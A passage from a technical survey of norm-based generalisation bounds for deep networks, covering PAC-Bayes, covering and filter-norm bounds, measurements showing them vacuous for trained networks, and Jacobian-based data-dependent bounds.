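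Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, obtain a similar expression by adding random noise to the trained weights. A PAC-Bayes bound compares the distribution of the noisy weights with a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. If both are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the prior is centred at zero, the distance between them (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the sum of the fᵢ² divided by 2σ². More noise therefore gives a better bound, as long as it rarely changes a prediction. The proof requires that, with probability at least 1/2, no score moves by γ/4 or more on any input. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i and its spectral norm is at most sᵢ/L, the output moves by at most

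$$e\,R_0\left(\prod_{j=1}^{L}s_j\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert U_i\rVert}{s_i}.$$

Each term is again a product of the norm entering the layer, the size of the change in its weights, and the magnification afterwards. The spectral norm of the noise is of order σ√(h ln(Lh)), which determines the largest permissible σ and gives

$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{L}s_i\cdot L\,\sqrt{h\ln(Lh)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{f_i^2}{s_i^2}}.$$

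Two extreme networks show how much the choice of norm matters. Both have ten layers of width 100, and every weight matrix has spectral norm 1. In one network every matrix is the identity, and in the other every matrix has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The table leaves out the logarithm in the PAC-Bayes expression.

| Method | C for identity matrices | C for single-entry matrices |
|---|---|---|
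| Peeling (2015) | 5.1 × 10¹² | 512 |
| Peeling inside an exponential | 4.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.7 |
| Covering | 3,162 | 32 |
| PAC-Bayes | 3,162 | 316 |

For the identity matrices, the bounds with Frobenius products are too large to be useful, because each layer contributes a factor of 10 even though it does not stretch its input. For the single-entry matrices, the exponential trick gives the smallest value. Its advantage over the covering bound is larger than these values show, because they omit the covering bound's extra factor of 72 ln(2h) ln n, which is about 4,100 for this width and 50,000 examples.

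Bartlett and colleagues show that, up to logarithmic factors, the PAC-Bayes bound is never smaller than theirs, because bᵢ is at most √h·fᵢ. bᵢ equals √h·fᵢ when all rows of the matrix have the same length, as in the identity matrix.

Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The VC bound depends on the number of parameters and is of order Lh/√n, so the corresponding value is 1,000 for both networks. Even when R₀ times the spectral product is no larger than the margin, the PAC-Bayes bound is tighter than the VC bound only if fᵢ is well below √(h/L)·sᵢ. Matrices of low rank or with many near-zero rows can satisfy this condition, but the identity matrix does not.

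The covering bound also depends on depth through its sum, which contributes a factor of at least L^(3/2) because bᵢ is never less than sᵢ. With 50,000 examples, this factor alone makes the bound vacuous beyond about 37 layers. Golowich and colleagues argue that such a dependence is not always necessary. A network with one unit in every hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight vector and then by a series of numbers, so it is no more complex than a single ReLU unit, however deep it is.

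Golowich et al. (2018) prove a second bound with no explicit dependence on the depth L. If the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than that of the spectral norms, at least one early layer must have nearly equal Frobenius and spectral norms. That layer's matrix is close to rank one and passes on little more than a single number, so the network behaves like a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. However, this bound shrinks with the sample size n only like n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, instead of n^(−1/2). Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, improves their first bound, which grows with the square root of depth. The new bound is never worse, and it has no explicit dependence on depth unless the limits on the spectral and Frobenius norms nearly coincide in almost all the initial layers. Neither result removes the product of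 norms, which is at least 2ᴸ if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2 or more.

### Rescaling one layer against the next

For every c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). So if we multiply W₁ by c and divide W₂ by c, the first hidden feature vector becomes c times as long, but all later vectors stay the same and the network computes the same function.

| | Before | After rescaling with c = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|
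| Spectral norm of layer 1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Norm of the hidden feature vector | 20 | 1 |
| Spectral norm of layer 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Product of the spectral norms | 12 | 12 |

All four expressions for C also stay the same, because the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ and fᵢ/sᵢ do not depend on the scale of a matrix. The product of the three factors in each layer is unchanged too. In layer 1, b₁ is multiplied by c and κ₁ by 1/c, and in layer 2, R₁ is multiplied by c and b₂ by 1/c. A smaller hidden feature norm therefore does not indicate a tighter bound if the next layer's weights have grown to compensate.

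Rescaling also connects the product to weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Neyshabur and colleagues (2015) show that, for a given product of Frobenius norms, this sum is smallest when all layers have the same norm. Ten layers with a product of 1,024 therefore have a sum of at least 40. Twenty layers with a sum of 80 can reach a product of about a million, so the product can grow exponentially with depth even if the sum grows only linearly.

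Rescaling the last layer alone, by contrast, changes the scores and the margins. Nagarajan uses this to show why a margin bound must include the weight norms. Suppose a bound had a complexity term of order R₀L√h/(γ√n), without weight norms. For ten layers of width 100, inputs of norm 1 and 50,000 examples, this expression is 0.45 at γ = 1. Now take a network that has memorised random labels in ten equally common classes, with all training margins above 1. Its test error is 90%. Multiplying the last weight matrix by 100 changes no prediction but raises every margin above 100, and at γ = 100 the expression is only 0.0045. Larger multiples would bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, apart from the confidence term, while the test error stayed at 90%, so no such bound can be true. Including the spectral norms prevents this because their product grows with the margins.

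### Why weight norms alone cannot avoid the product

A class defined only by a limit on the product of spectral norms contains linear functions almost as large as the product permits, so no sharper analysis of its Rademacher complexity can remove the product. These linear functions can be built from pairs of ReLU units, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) uses such pairs for a different matrix norm, and the idea carries over to spectral norms.

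Let r be the limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms, and let u be any vector of length 1. The first layer has two units, which compute ReLU(u·x) and ReLU(−u·x), and its spectral norm is √2. The middle layers copy these two numbers with an identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1. The last layer outputs r/2 times their difference and has spectral norm r/√2. The product of the norms is r, and the network computes (r/2)u·x.

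The class therefore contains every linear function with a weight norm up to r/2. Awasthi and colleagues' result for linear classes then gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) \;\ge\; \frac{r}{2\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{R_{\mathrm{rms}}}{\sqrt n},$$

where R_rms is the root-mean-square norm of the training inputs. With r = 1,024, inputs of norm 1 and 50,000 examples, the complexity is at least 1.6, so the middle term of the margin bound is at least 3.2 at γ = 1. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind by the same reduction to linear functions. It holds for any training inputs and requires only that the non-output layers have width 2 or more.

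Maiale and colleagues use the largest sum of absolute values in any row as a matrix's norm, and their upper and lower bounds are both proportional to the product of these norms. With eleven weight matrices and 3,072 input features equal to ±1, the upper bound is about 17 times the lower one.

Because of the ReLU, the product of the norms cannot be replaced with the norm of the product matrix, which is smaller when successive layers stretch different directions. Suppose the first layer maps a number x to the pair (x, −x) and the second adds the two entries. The product matrix is 1 − 1 = 0, but with a ReLU in between, the network computes the absolute value of x.

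Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro give a lower bound on the number of examples needed. They take all m = 2ᴰ inputs whose D entries are each ±1. The first layer has one unit for each input, active only on that input, and the second layer weights each unit by the desired label. This network can fit every labelling of the m inputs with a margin of 1, and its product of Frobenius norms grows roughly in proportion to m. Learning with a product of P can therefore require a number of examples roughly proportional to P, whereas the upper bounds are proportional to P². Under weight decay, the product can still grow exponentially with depth, so the number of examples needed can too.

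Limiting the spectral norms is not enough to make a bound independent of width. Golowich and colleagues prove that the complexity can then exceed what the product alone suggests by a factor of √h, where h is the width. Limiting the Frobenius norms avoids this factor. Their lower bound applies to specially chosen inputs and losses, and for networks with more than one layer it uses an activation that does not act entry by entry, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks. They also treat the network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function to get an upper bound that contains only the spectral product and holds at any depth. But this bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) for n examples with d features, so 50,000 examples with 3,072 features reduce it by less than half a percent.

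These results leave room for bounds that use more information than the weight norms. The linear function in the construction magnifies its inputs by r/2, but a trained network with the same norms may magnify them far less. A class that also limits the magnification measured at the training inputs can exclude the linear function, and the lower bound then no longer applies. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues contains only the spectral product, so it does not show that the sum in their upper bound is necessary. They leave open whether an average over the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constants of the activation functions.

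### A unified PAC-Bayesian framework

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, revise the noise in the PAC-Bayes argument. The earlier proof adds equally strong noise to every weight, although some changes to the weights affect the output much more than others. The new framework describes these differences with a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that weight noise u changes no score by more than ‖Au‖. It then picks the covariance of the noise that minimises an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Up to an overall scale, this covariance is

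$$\left(I + \frac{65\,\lVert w\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\,A^{\top}A\right)^{-1},$$

where w is the vector of all weights and 65 is a rounded constant. The noise is therefore weakest in the directions to which the output is most sensitive.

Different assumptions about A lead to different bounds. Each bound replaces h ln(Lh) under the square root with a width or size factor and keeps a product over the layers.

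| Assumption about A | Factor in place of h ln(Lh) | What multiplies across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal: equal sensitivity within a layer | h² | sᵢ |
| Diagonal, with residual connections | h² | sᵢ + 1 |
| Low rank: only K directions per layer matter, for K classes | K | sᵢ |
| Circular convolution | K | largest frequency response of the filter |
| Ordinary linear convolution | k, the filter length | sum of the filter's absolute weights |

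For ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes, ignoring constants, the low-rank version reduces the complexity term by a factor of about 30, while the diagonal version increases it by a factor of about 10. If every layer has spectral norm 2, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024 in both versions. The convolutional versions also count the weights of a shared filter once instead of at every position where it is applied.

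The improvement from the low-rank version depends on a strong condition on A. This condition must hold for all inputs, but the K directions come from the derivative of the scores with respect to the weights, which can differ between inputs. Yi and colleagues state that if the architecture does not enforce the assumed structure, the bound holds only in the looser diagonal form.

They also write that residual connections prevent exponential amplification across depth, but their formula supports this only when the added corrections are small. If the correction in each of ten layers has spectral norm 0.1, the product is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, but with a norm of 1.1 it is 2.1¹⁰ ≈ 1,668. The product stays bounded as layers are added only if the sum of the corrections' norms does too.

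## How large the terms are in trained networks

Calculating C requires the weights and margins of a particular network. A value far above 100% may come from the product of the norms, from factors that depend on the number of layers and connections, or from small margins. Researchers have measured these quantities since 2017, mostly in small image classifiers, and the results depend heavily on the training method.

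### Growth during training

Bartlett and colleagues tracked the product of AlexNet's spectral norms throughout training. They removed batch normalisation, weight decay and all other regularisation, and used plain stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 for every data set. On CIFAR-10, the generalisation gap levelled off at about 30 percentage points with true labels and reached about 90 with random labels.

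The product of the spectral norms rose with the gap in both cases, whereas the Euclidean norm of the weights did not follow the gap. But the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, so a bound proportional to the product alone would have got worse during a long stretch of training in which the gap hardly changed. When Bartlett and colleagues divided the product by the margins, the ratio slowly fell.

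Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network without bias terms enlarges the margins and the product of the weight norms by the same factor, without changing any prediction. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the weights also lowers cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. With two classes, the loss on a correctly classified example with margin m is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000002 at m = 13. Training with this loss can therefore keep enlarging the weights long after the network has fitted every example.

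Bartlett and colleagues rescaled their curves for display, so the curves show how the product changes but not its size. They report the distribution of normalised margins over the training set rather than a single value for the bound. They divide each margin by R_rms·C/√n, where R_rms is the root-mean-square norm of the inputs and C is the covering expression. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a threshold at a normalised margin of g gives a complexity term of 1/g, so larger normalised margins mean a tighter bound.

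These distributions put the data sets in a sensible order. The normalised margins were much larger for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many methods reach a test error of about 1%, than for CIFAR-10. When both had random labels, MNIST had slightly smaller margins than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 classes, had a large test error and margins almost as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Random images with the same means and correlations as the CIFAR-10 photographs gave even smaller margins.

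The distribution of normalised margins for CIFAR-10 stabilised between epochs 10 and 160, even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay at strengths up to 10⁻⁴ did not visibly improve the distribution. All these comparisons use one architecture and one training method, so they test whether the bound reflects the difficulty of the data, but not how it responds to width, depth or the choice of optimiser.

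### Growth with the training set

In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter found that the norms in a bound can grow quickly enough with the size of the training set, n, to outweigh the factor 1/√n, so that more data does not tighten the bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis summarise the result as showing that some common bounds based on spectral norms increase with n while the measured error decreases.

The complexity term R₀C/(γ√n) increases with n only if C/γ grows faster than √n. In a deep network, small increases in each layer's spectral norm can cause this. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples multiplies √n by 3.16. In a ten-layer network, increasing each spectral norm by 12% multiplies their product by about the same amount, so the extra data doesn't improve the bound if the margins and the ratios bᵢ/sᵢ stay the same. An increase of 20% per layer would nearly double the bound. In a three-layer network,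 each norm would have to grow by 47% to cancel the benefit of the extra data.

Test error typically falls as a power of the training set size n, with an exponent that depends mainly on the data. A bound that rises with n has the wrong trend, which better constants cannot correct. Valle-Pérez and Louis therefore list the right dependence on n as a requirement for a theory of generalisation, separate from non-vacuous values.

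Nagarajan's 2021 thesis shows that in some example settings with overparameterised models, every uniform bound is vacuous, so replacing one weight norm with another cannot help. The result does not establish this for every trained network.

### Average and worst-case rankings

A vacuous bound with the wrong dependence on n might still rank networks trained on the same data by how well they generalise. Jiang and colleagues tested this in 2019 with more than 40 measures, mostly based on norms or on the flatness of the training loss around the final weights. Their networks resembled Network-in-Network, an early convolutional design, and they did not systematically vary the difficulty or amount of data.

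This difference in design helps explain why the product of spectral norms performed well in the AlexNet experiments and poorly in the ranking study. Random labels make the task much harder, so the network needs larger weights relative to its margins to fit them. Changing the learning rate or depth can alter the norms for reasons largely unrelated to the task's difficulty.

Jiang and colleagues reported performance averaged over many comparisons. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues, argues that an average can hide serious failures. Suppose a measure has a Kendall's τ of 0.8 when any of five settings changes and −0.8 when a sixth changes. Its average is 0.53, but anyone using it to choose the sixth setting would usually choose wrongly. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore examined worst-case performance and also varied the data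 set and the number of training examples. They found that measures could correlate with generalisation in the right direction for some changes and random seeds and fail badly for others.

One proposed explanation for the poor rankings is the training loss. Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* that Jiang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy, which drives the norms up once a network fits its training data. The norms then depend partly on how long and how fast training continued. This would produce a negative correlation only if the networks that generalise better also tended to have larger norms, and the margins did not grow enough to compensate.

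### Filter norms instead of matrix norms

Convolutional layers make the classical bounds especially large. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at many positions in an image, so writing it as a single matrix requires a copy of the filters for each position. With d positions, the matrix's Frobenius norm is √d times that of the filters. A layer with 256 positions therefore multiplies the product of norms by an extra factor of 16.

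Galanti and colleagues prove a bound in which only the filter norms multiply. Let ρ be the product of the Frobenius norms of the filters in all layers but the last, times the spectral norm of the last layer. Let kᵢ be the number of positions in the previous layer that each position in layer i reads, and k_max the largest of these numbers. Finally, let p be the root-mean-square norm of a single pixel over the training images, for the pixel where it is largest. Then

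$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{2L\ln(2k_{\max})}\right)p\,\sqrt{k_1k_2\cdots k_L}.$$

The proof peels off layers inside an exponential, as Golowich and colleagues do, but it follows one position at a time. Each position depends on only kᵢ positions in the layer below. The proof replaces the sum over these positions with kᵢ times the largest term, which introduces a factor of √kᵢ instead of √d for the whole layer.

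In the most favourable case, the factors √kᵢ do not increase the bound overall. An example is a ten-layer network in which each position reads two neighbouring positions without overlap, so that 1,024 pixels are reduced to a single output. The square root of the product of the kᵢ is then 32. If all pixels have the same norm, p is 1/32 of the norm of the whole image, which cancels the factor of 32. Treating the layers as full matrices would make the bound larger by a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4), which is about 5.9 million for ten layers.

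The improvement comes from sparse connections and does not require weight sharing, where a layer uses the same filters at every position. If the filters differ between positions, the theorem uses the largest filter norm in each layer. Galanti and colleagues take this as evidence that sparsity matters more than weight sharing for the success of convolutional networks. The theorem supports this claim only indirectly, because it compares upper bounds, not the test errors of networks with and without sharing.

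Galanti and colleagues ran their main experiment on two classes from CIFAR-5m, a collection of six million mostly synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. Both networks had four convolutional layers, followed by one or two fully connected layers. They used weight normalisation, which stores the direction and length of the weights separately, and kept the lengths constant in every layer but the last. They applied weight decay to the last layer and trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. The table gives averages over five runs.

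| Training examples | ρ, five layers | ρ/√n | Gap (points) | ρ, six layers | ρ/√n | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.5 | 4.45 | 18.2 | 277.8 | 12.43 | 21.0 |
| 5,000 | 68.4 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 298.3 | 4.22 | 2.8 |
| 20,000 | 64.3 | 0.46 | 0.3 | 272.2 | 1.93 | 1.0 |
| 182,394 | 65.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 259.4 | 0.61 | 0.2 |

Unlike the norms that Nagarajan and Kolter measured, ρ does not keep growing with the training set, so ρ/√n falls steadily. This is largely because the training method lets only the last layer's norm change, so small increases in many layers cannot multiply.

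Galanti and colleagues call their bounds "almost non-vacuous" on simple classification problems, but they compare the gap with ρ/√n, treating the depth and the input norms as constants. The remaining factors in the theorem are large for these networks. In the five-layer network, the four layers of 3 × 3 filters contribute √(9⁴) = 81. The last layer takes input from 25 positions and contributes another factor of 5, and the factor containing L is about 7.3. If p is 1, these factors multiply ρ/√n by about 2,900. With 182,394 examples, ρ/√n is 0.15, so the limit on the Rademacher complexity is roughly 450. The bound on the gap contains twice this complexity, or about 90,000 percentage points, so the full bound is vacuous.

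The theorem on test error also assumes that the network's outputs equal the labels exactly on the training set. The trained networks had training errors of about 2% to 3% on the larger samples, so a valid guarantee for them would need a version of the theorem with margins.

ρ/√n gives mixed results as a measure for comparing networks. With 182,394 examples, it was four times as large for the six-layer network as for the five-layer one, although the six-layer network had the lower test error (1.9% against 2.6%). The two networks also differed in their fixed lengths and weight decay, so the extra layer may not be the only cause.

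In further experiments on MNIST, ρ/√n generally decreased as the depth rose from six to eight layers, as did the gap. It hardly changed as the number of channels rose from 50 to 1,500, although the number of parameters grew with the square of that number. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, ρ/√n grew at about the same rate as the gap once the network performed well. These comparisons again leave out the factors √kᵢ, which triple the full bound with each additional layer of 3 × 3 filters unless ρ falls to compensate.

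### Values for ordinarily trained networks

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without controlling the norms, then evaluated a multiclass margin version of the same theorem on both. They set the margin threshold to 1 and the confidence level to 99%, and averaged over five runs.

| | Small network on MNIST | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
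|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Norm-based bound | 3.14 × 10⁸ % | 3.80 × 10²¹ % |
| Partition-based bound | 86.55% | 90.58% |
| Bound through a compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound through a PAC-Bayes network | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound through a network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

If the norms stayed fixed, the norm-based bound for ResNet18 would fall below 100% only with about 10³⁹ times as many training images. Bazinet and colleagues, like Galanti and colleagues, attribute the large values to cross-entropy. If they are right, the margins should have grown too, and a margin threshold of 1 may be lower than necessary. But raising the threshold to 100 would reduce the complexity term by only two orders of magnitude, while the bound exceeds 100% by nineteen.

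The architecture accounts for part of this excess. A path through the sixteen layers of 3 × 3 filters in ResNet18's residual blocks contributes a factor of 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, regardless of the weights. The √n factor roughly cancels with the depth and constant factors. The remaining roughly twelve orders of magnitude must therefore come mainly from the product of the filter norms.

Batch normalisation (BN) makes the product of the layers' weight norms hard to interpret. The standard ResNet18 has a BN layer after each convolution. If we multiply a convolution's weights by 10, the BN layer cancels the change once it has updated its statistics. The network then computes practically the same function, but the product of the raw weights' norms is ten times as large. The effective weights, which include BN's rescaling, do not have this ambiguity. Any ranking study that computes norms for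 networks with BN has to choose between raw and effective weights.

Counting parameters can give a much smaller value than multiplying norms. Philip Long and Hanie Sedghi proved a bound for convolutional networks in 2020 that, as Galanti and colleagues summarise it, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{N\left(\sum_i s_i+\ln(1/\gamma)\right)}{n}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18 with 23 million parameters, and 50,000 images, √(N/n) is about 21. Even if the spectral norms add up to 1,000, the expression is only about 680 at γ = 1. This is still vacuous, but it is far below the norm-based value for ResNet18 because the layers' norms add up under a square root instead of multiplying.

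Bazinet and colleagues obtain much tighter bounds by training a second network that has a good guarantee of its own and measuring how often the two networks disagree on unlabelled images that neither was trained on. The original network's test error can exceed the second network's by at most the probability that they disagree. For ResNet18, when the second network is a compressed one, its bound is 20.15% and the allowance for disagreement is 14.91 percentage points, which gives a bound of 35.06% for the original network. The random-subset version is tighter because it tests the second network on labelled examples left out of its training, so that network's complexity does not matter. Unlike the norm-based bound, all these methods need additional images.

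The partition-based bound comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, the 2025 paper that reported high correlations with test error on ImageNet. The bound divides the inputs into regions and uses the number of training examples in each. Bazinet and colleagues object that the regions were chosen using the training set, which appears to violate the theorem's assumptions. Choosing them on separate images gave the values in the table, which are close to the 90% error of random guessing. Random regions, which need no extra images, gave vacuous bounds.

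In their 2026 comparison of methods, Bazinet and colleagues classify norm-based bounds as vacuous, although they can be computed for an unmodified network without additional data. They add that many other bounds of this type cannot be evaluated because they contain unknown universal constants or require a limit on the norm of every possible input. Galanti and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their own bounds were "not practical in general".

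## Bounds that use measured norms or the whole set of singular values

The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on how much a network can magnify any input, but a trained network may magnify its actual inputs much less. Some generalisation bounds therefore replace the product with feature norms and magnifications measured on the training data. Others use all the singular values of a matrix, so that a matrix that stretches only a few directions counts as simpler than one that stretches them all.

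### Putting the measurements into the loss

*Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation* (Wei and Ma, 2019) measures the feature norm of every hidden layer and the Jacobian norm between every pair of layers. The Jacobian between two layers contains the partial derivatives of the later layer's features with respect to the earlier layer's. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which a very small change can grow between the two layers at a given input. For the earlier pair of matrices that undo each other's stretching, this norm is 1, while the product of their spectral norms is 4.

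The class of all networks with small Jacobians on the training set depends on that set, so a uniform bound does not apply to it. Wei and Ma instead keep the class fixed and change the loss. If z is a loss between 0 and 1, the augmented loss is

$$\tilde z = 1 + (z-1)\prod_j I_j .$$

Each I_j is a soft indicator for one measured quantity, such as the feature norm of the third layer. It equals 1 while the quantity is at most a limit c, then falls linearly to 0 at 2c. If all the quantities are within their limits, the augmented loss equals z. If one of them reaches twice its limit, the augmented loss is 1, even if the network classifies the example correctly. For example, if z is 0.2, one indicator is 0.5 and the others are 1, the augmented loss is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

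The augmented loss is never smaller than z, and the two are equal on the training set if the limits are at least as large as the largest values measured there. Therefore

$$\text{test } z - \text{training } z \;\le\; \text{test } \tilde z - \text{training } \tilde z ,$$

and a uniform bound for the augmented loss also limits the gap for z. The limits must be fixed in advance, but a grid of possible limits, like the one for the weight-norm budget B, allows us to choose them after training.

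The covering argument also requires that a small error in any layer's features changes the augmented loss only slightly. This holds where an indicator is zero, because the augmented loss is constant there. Elsewhere, all the measured quantities are below twice their limits, but the indicators themselves change with the features. Wei and Ma first considered indicators for the feature norms and for the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer. By the chain rule, this derivative is a product of the Jacobians of all later layers, which also change with the features, and these indicators do not limit how fast the product changes.

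Wei and Ma solve this by adding an indicator for the Jacobian of every stretch of consecutive layers. They count activations as separate layers, so a network with ten weight matrices has 19 layers and 190 such stretches. They then write a change in a product of Jacobians as a sum in which each term changes only one factor, and the indicators limit the products before and after that factor. The resulting Lipschitz constant is a polynomial in these limits, whereas the product of spectral norms can grow exponentially with depth.

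The augmented loss depends directly on every hidden feature vector and every Jacobian, so it is no longer a simple chain of functions. Wei and Ma therefore extend the covering lemma to general computational graphs and cover both the layers and their derivatives.

### The theorem and its price

Let t be the largest norm of any input or hidden feature vector on the training set, and let σ be the largest Jacobian norm between any two layers, also on the training set. Suppose both are at least 1 and the network classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least γ. As before, bᵢ is the (2,1) norm of Wᵢ, and let eᵢ be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Up to constants and logarithms, the simplified theorem is

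$$\text{test error} \lesssim \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left[\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\gamma}+L^3\sigma^2\Big)\,t\,\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^L b_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2} + L^2\sigma\,\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^L e_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\right] + L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The part with σt/γ contains the usual product of feature norm, weight size and magnification by later layers, but uses measured values for the feature norm and the magnification. The lower bounds for classes defined by weight norms do not rule out such a bound, because the augmented loss also depends on the Jacobians at the training inputs.

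The term L³σ²t comes from controlling the Jacobians, which change from input to input. The indicators can change gradually only if the Jacobians do, and this requires an activation function with a Lipschitz derivative. This excludes the ReLU, whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Wei and Ma attribute the unusual powers of σ mostly to simplifying the full theorem, which uses a separate Jacobian norm for each pair of layers.

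For shallow networks, the bound that uses measured norms can be looser than one that uses the product of the spectral norms. With ten layers, 50,000 examples, and t, σ, γ and all the weight norms set to 1, the expression in brackets divided by √n is about 180, or 18,000%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives 14% for the same values, because the product of the spectral norms is only 1. The confidence term in the measured-norm bound also grows with depth and is 9.6 percentage points for ten layers at δ = 0.01.

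In deeper networks with larger weights, the comparison can reverse. With twenty layers of spectral norm 3, the product of the spectral norms is about 3.5 billion. If t and σ are both 10 and γ is 1, then (σ/γ + L³σ²)t is about 8 million. Wei and Ma's formula uses bᵢ where the covering bound has bᵢ/sᵢ, which makes their expression larger by a factor of 3 in this example. It is still smaller than the one in the covering bound by a factor of more than 100.

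### A WideResNet with and without batch normalisation

Wei and Ma compared two versions of a 16-layer WideResNet, a residual network with unusually many channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10 with and without BN. For each training image they computed

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert J_i\rVert}{\gamma},$$

where hᵢ is the output of the i-th of the network's three blocks, Jᵢ is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to that output, and γ is the image's own margin. They plotted the 100 largest values on a logarithmic scale and reported that the sum "blows up" without BN.

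Rescaling the weights cannot explain this difference, because rescaling one layer against the next, or the last layer alone, does not change the sum. This makes the comparison more informative than one based only on feature norms.

However, the sum leaves out parts of the bound: the (2,1) norms of the weights, the terms with higher powers of σ, and most of the layers. Using the 100 largest values, which come from 0.2% of the training images, suits a theorem based on maxima, but these values do not describe a typical image. A standard WideResNet also uses ReLUs, which the theorem excludes. The experiment supports the claim that BN reduces the leading term, but it does not give a guaranteed error rate for either network.

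Wei and Ma also tested whether reducing the Jacobians directly lowers the test error. They reasoned that normalisation layers already control the feature norms, so penalising the Jacobians should control the product of the feature norms and the Jacobians. For each selected layer, the penalty is the squared length of the derivative of the margin with respect to that layer's output, and it applies only when this square is at least 0.1. The margin is a single number, so its derivative is a vector and takes little computation.

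| Training setting | Normalisation | Test error without the penalty | Test error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | BN | 4.43% | – |
| Low learning rate (0.01) | BN | 5.98% | 5.46% |
| No data augmentation | BN | 10.44% | 8.25% |
| LN in place of BN | LN | 6.20% | 5.57% |
| No normalisation | None | 6.65% | – |

The penalty lowered the actual error in all three comparisons, most without data augmentation, where the error fell by about a fifth. But none of the penalised networks did as well as the standard one with BN, and Wei and Ma give no result for adding the penalty to standard training. They also tuned the strength of the penalty. The experiment shows that Jacobian penalties can help when training is otherwise handicapped, but not how much the bound itself fell.

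### Small pre-activations, compression and hidden patches

Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used related measurements in 2018. As Wei and Ma summarise it, their argument relies on noise stability, meaning that noise added at one layer has little effect on later layers. A noise-stable network has a compressed version with few parameters. Arora and colleagues prove a bound for that version, but not for the original network, whose errors may differ. Extending the guarantee to the original network requires a limit on how often the two networks' predictions differ, as in the method of Bazinet and colleagues.

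Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved a bound for the original ReLU network in a 2019 paper on noise resilience. Like the proof of the PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues, their proof adds random noise to the weights, but their bound depends polynomially on measured feature norms and Jacobian norms. However, it also grows with the inverse of the pre-activations, the numbers that enter the ReLUs. A ReLU network behaves linearly near an input as long as no unit switches on or off. If a pre-activation is close to zero, even weak noise can switch the unit, and the measured Jacobian then no longer describes the noisy network.

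Trained networks almost always have some tiny pre-activations. Suppose a network has 5,000 hidden units and 50,000 training examples, and its 250 million pre-activations are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The one closest to zero is typically about 4 × 10⁻⁹ in size. In a PAC-Bayes bound with Gaussian noise, making the noise 100 times weaker makes the complexity term 100 times larger, so noise weak enough for the smallest pre-activation would make the bound enormous. Wei and Ma report that Nagarajan and Kolter found the inverse pre-activations to be large in practice.

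Wei and Ma avoid this dependence on inverse pre-activations by requiring smooth activations, but their bound has an additional factor of the Jacobian norm. Their method can also produce a bound for ReLU networks if one adds soft indicators for the pre-activations, but that bound again depends on the inverse pre-activations. It is less clear how to extend Nagarajan and Kolter's argument to smooth activations, because the argument relies on a derivative that is constant on each side of zero.

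The convolutional bound of Ledent and colleagues, which appeared in its final form in 2021, pairs a measured feature norm with a weight norm. In its simplest version, the network has a convolutional layer followed by a fully connected layer. Apart from logarithms and an absolute constant, the complexity term is K/√n, where

$$K^{2/3} = \left[p_0\,a_1\max\!\Big(\frac{1}{p_1},\,\frac{\sqrt w\,a_*}{\gamma}\Big)\right]^{2/3} + \left[\frac{p_1\,a_2}{\gamma}\right]^{2/3}.$$

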